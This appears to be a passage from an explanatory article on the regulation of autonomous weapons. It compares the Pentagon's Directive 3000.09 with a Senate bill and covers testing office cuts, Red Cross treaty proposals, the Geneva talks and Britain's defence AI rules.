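The Pentagon can easily change Directive 3000.09 because it writes the directive itself. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill by Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed, would turn much of the directive into law.

| | 2023 directive | Coons–Reed bill |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Three senior officials | Under secretary for research, who consults the vice chairman before fielding |
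| Approval lasts | Until the weapon or its use changes substantially | Three years |
| Supervised defence against sudden attacks | Exempt from senior review only | Exempt from review and from the bill's testing rules |
| Required reliability | No figure | No figure |

The bill's three-year limit is an improvement for weapons that stay the same while the enemy changes. It helps less with software that changes every few weeks, because the bill also treats "substantially similar" variants as approved without defining the phrase. On air defence, the bill is weaker than the directive, at least on paper, because it exempts weapons like Patriot from its testing clauses. The directive's own clauses would presumably still apply to them.

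Another unusual exception in the bill would let the defense secretary, after a review, exempt a weapon that no person continuously monitors. The weapon would have to be safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives, and the exemption could go ahead only if no defense committee in Congress objected within 30 days. The principle is sensible because it compares the machine with the people it would replace. But applying it requires error rates for both, and these are rarely published for either.

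On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee included a framework based largely on this bill in its draft of the annual defence policy act. According to Liang, the committee's text adds a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Weapons would also have to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets. These may be the most useful clauses in the proposal. The repository would resemble the crash reports that driverless-car operators must file, and the records would be the kind of log that nobody has published for the Zaporizhzhia drone. Near misses, such as the second missile from USS Gettysburg, are more common than disasters and reveal the same faults.

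The House Armed Services Committee approved a shorter version that tells the Pentagon to update its directive but lets it decide more of the content. In the July/August issue of *Arms Control Today*, Liang wrote that it was uncertain whether the Senate text would pass the full Congress.

The Senate text would make DOT&E, the independent test office, responsible for ensuring that these weapons work in realistic conditions. In the Coons–Reed bill, that duty applies whether or not a weapon is on the office's oversight list, which in February included only about one in seven fast-track programmes. Yet the Pentagon's budget request for the coming year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, and in May 2025 Hegseth had already ordered its staff cut by about half, to 46 people. Unless Congress rejects the request, the office would have to test more weapons with a third of the money or accept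 results from the programmes trying to field them.

### The Red Cross and the talks in Geneva

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, has called since 2021 for a treaty banning autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and autonomous weapons that target people. It recommends that all other autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military by nature, in places without civilians, for a limited time and over a limited area, and that a person be able to intervene.

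These limits can partly make up for imperfect perception. If a weapon makes one false detection for every 100 square kilometres it searches, confining it to 5 square kilometres reduces the expected number to 0.05 per mission without improving the software.

Predictability is different from accuracy. A recogniser that is right 99% of the time in clear air and 70% in fog is fairly predictable if someone has measured both figures and keeps it out of fog, but unpredictable if nobody has tested it in fog. The first ban would therefore depend on test evidence as much as the US directive does, and countries would have to agree on how much evidence is enough.

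Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Under their current mandate, they were to draft elements of an agreement by consensus and report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. Consensus gives every country a veto, and Russia has long opposed a new treaty. Supporters have therefore also turned to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3 for further consultations, but such resolutions are not binding.

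A new treaty would bind only the countries that joined it, whatever the review conference decided, and inspectors would struggle to check compliance. They can count missiles, but they can't tell from the outside whether a drone's software waits for an operator to approve a strike. A software update could also remove that step after the inspection.

### The British rules

Britain's Ministry of Defence issued its rules on dependable AI, Joint Service Publication 936, in November 2024. They cover AI throughout defence, including software like Maven that the US directive leaves out. Each main part of the ministry has a senior officer responsible for AI, and project teams must manage the risks of AI from design to disposal. Since 2022, Britain has opposed weapon systems that choose and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase about as vague as the American "appropriate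 levels".

Like the Pentagon, Britain's Ministry of Defence lets each project set its own required reliability. But general British safety practice demands more of developers, who must reduce risks to life until a further precaution would cost grossly more than it is worth, and must justify stopping there. As a guideline, Britain's workplace safety regulator treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for members of the public. No comparable British figure seems to exist for civilians who live near a weapon's target.
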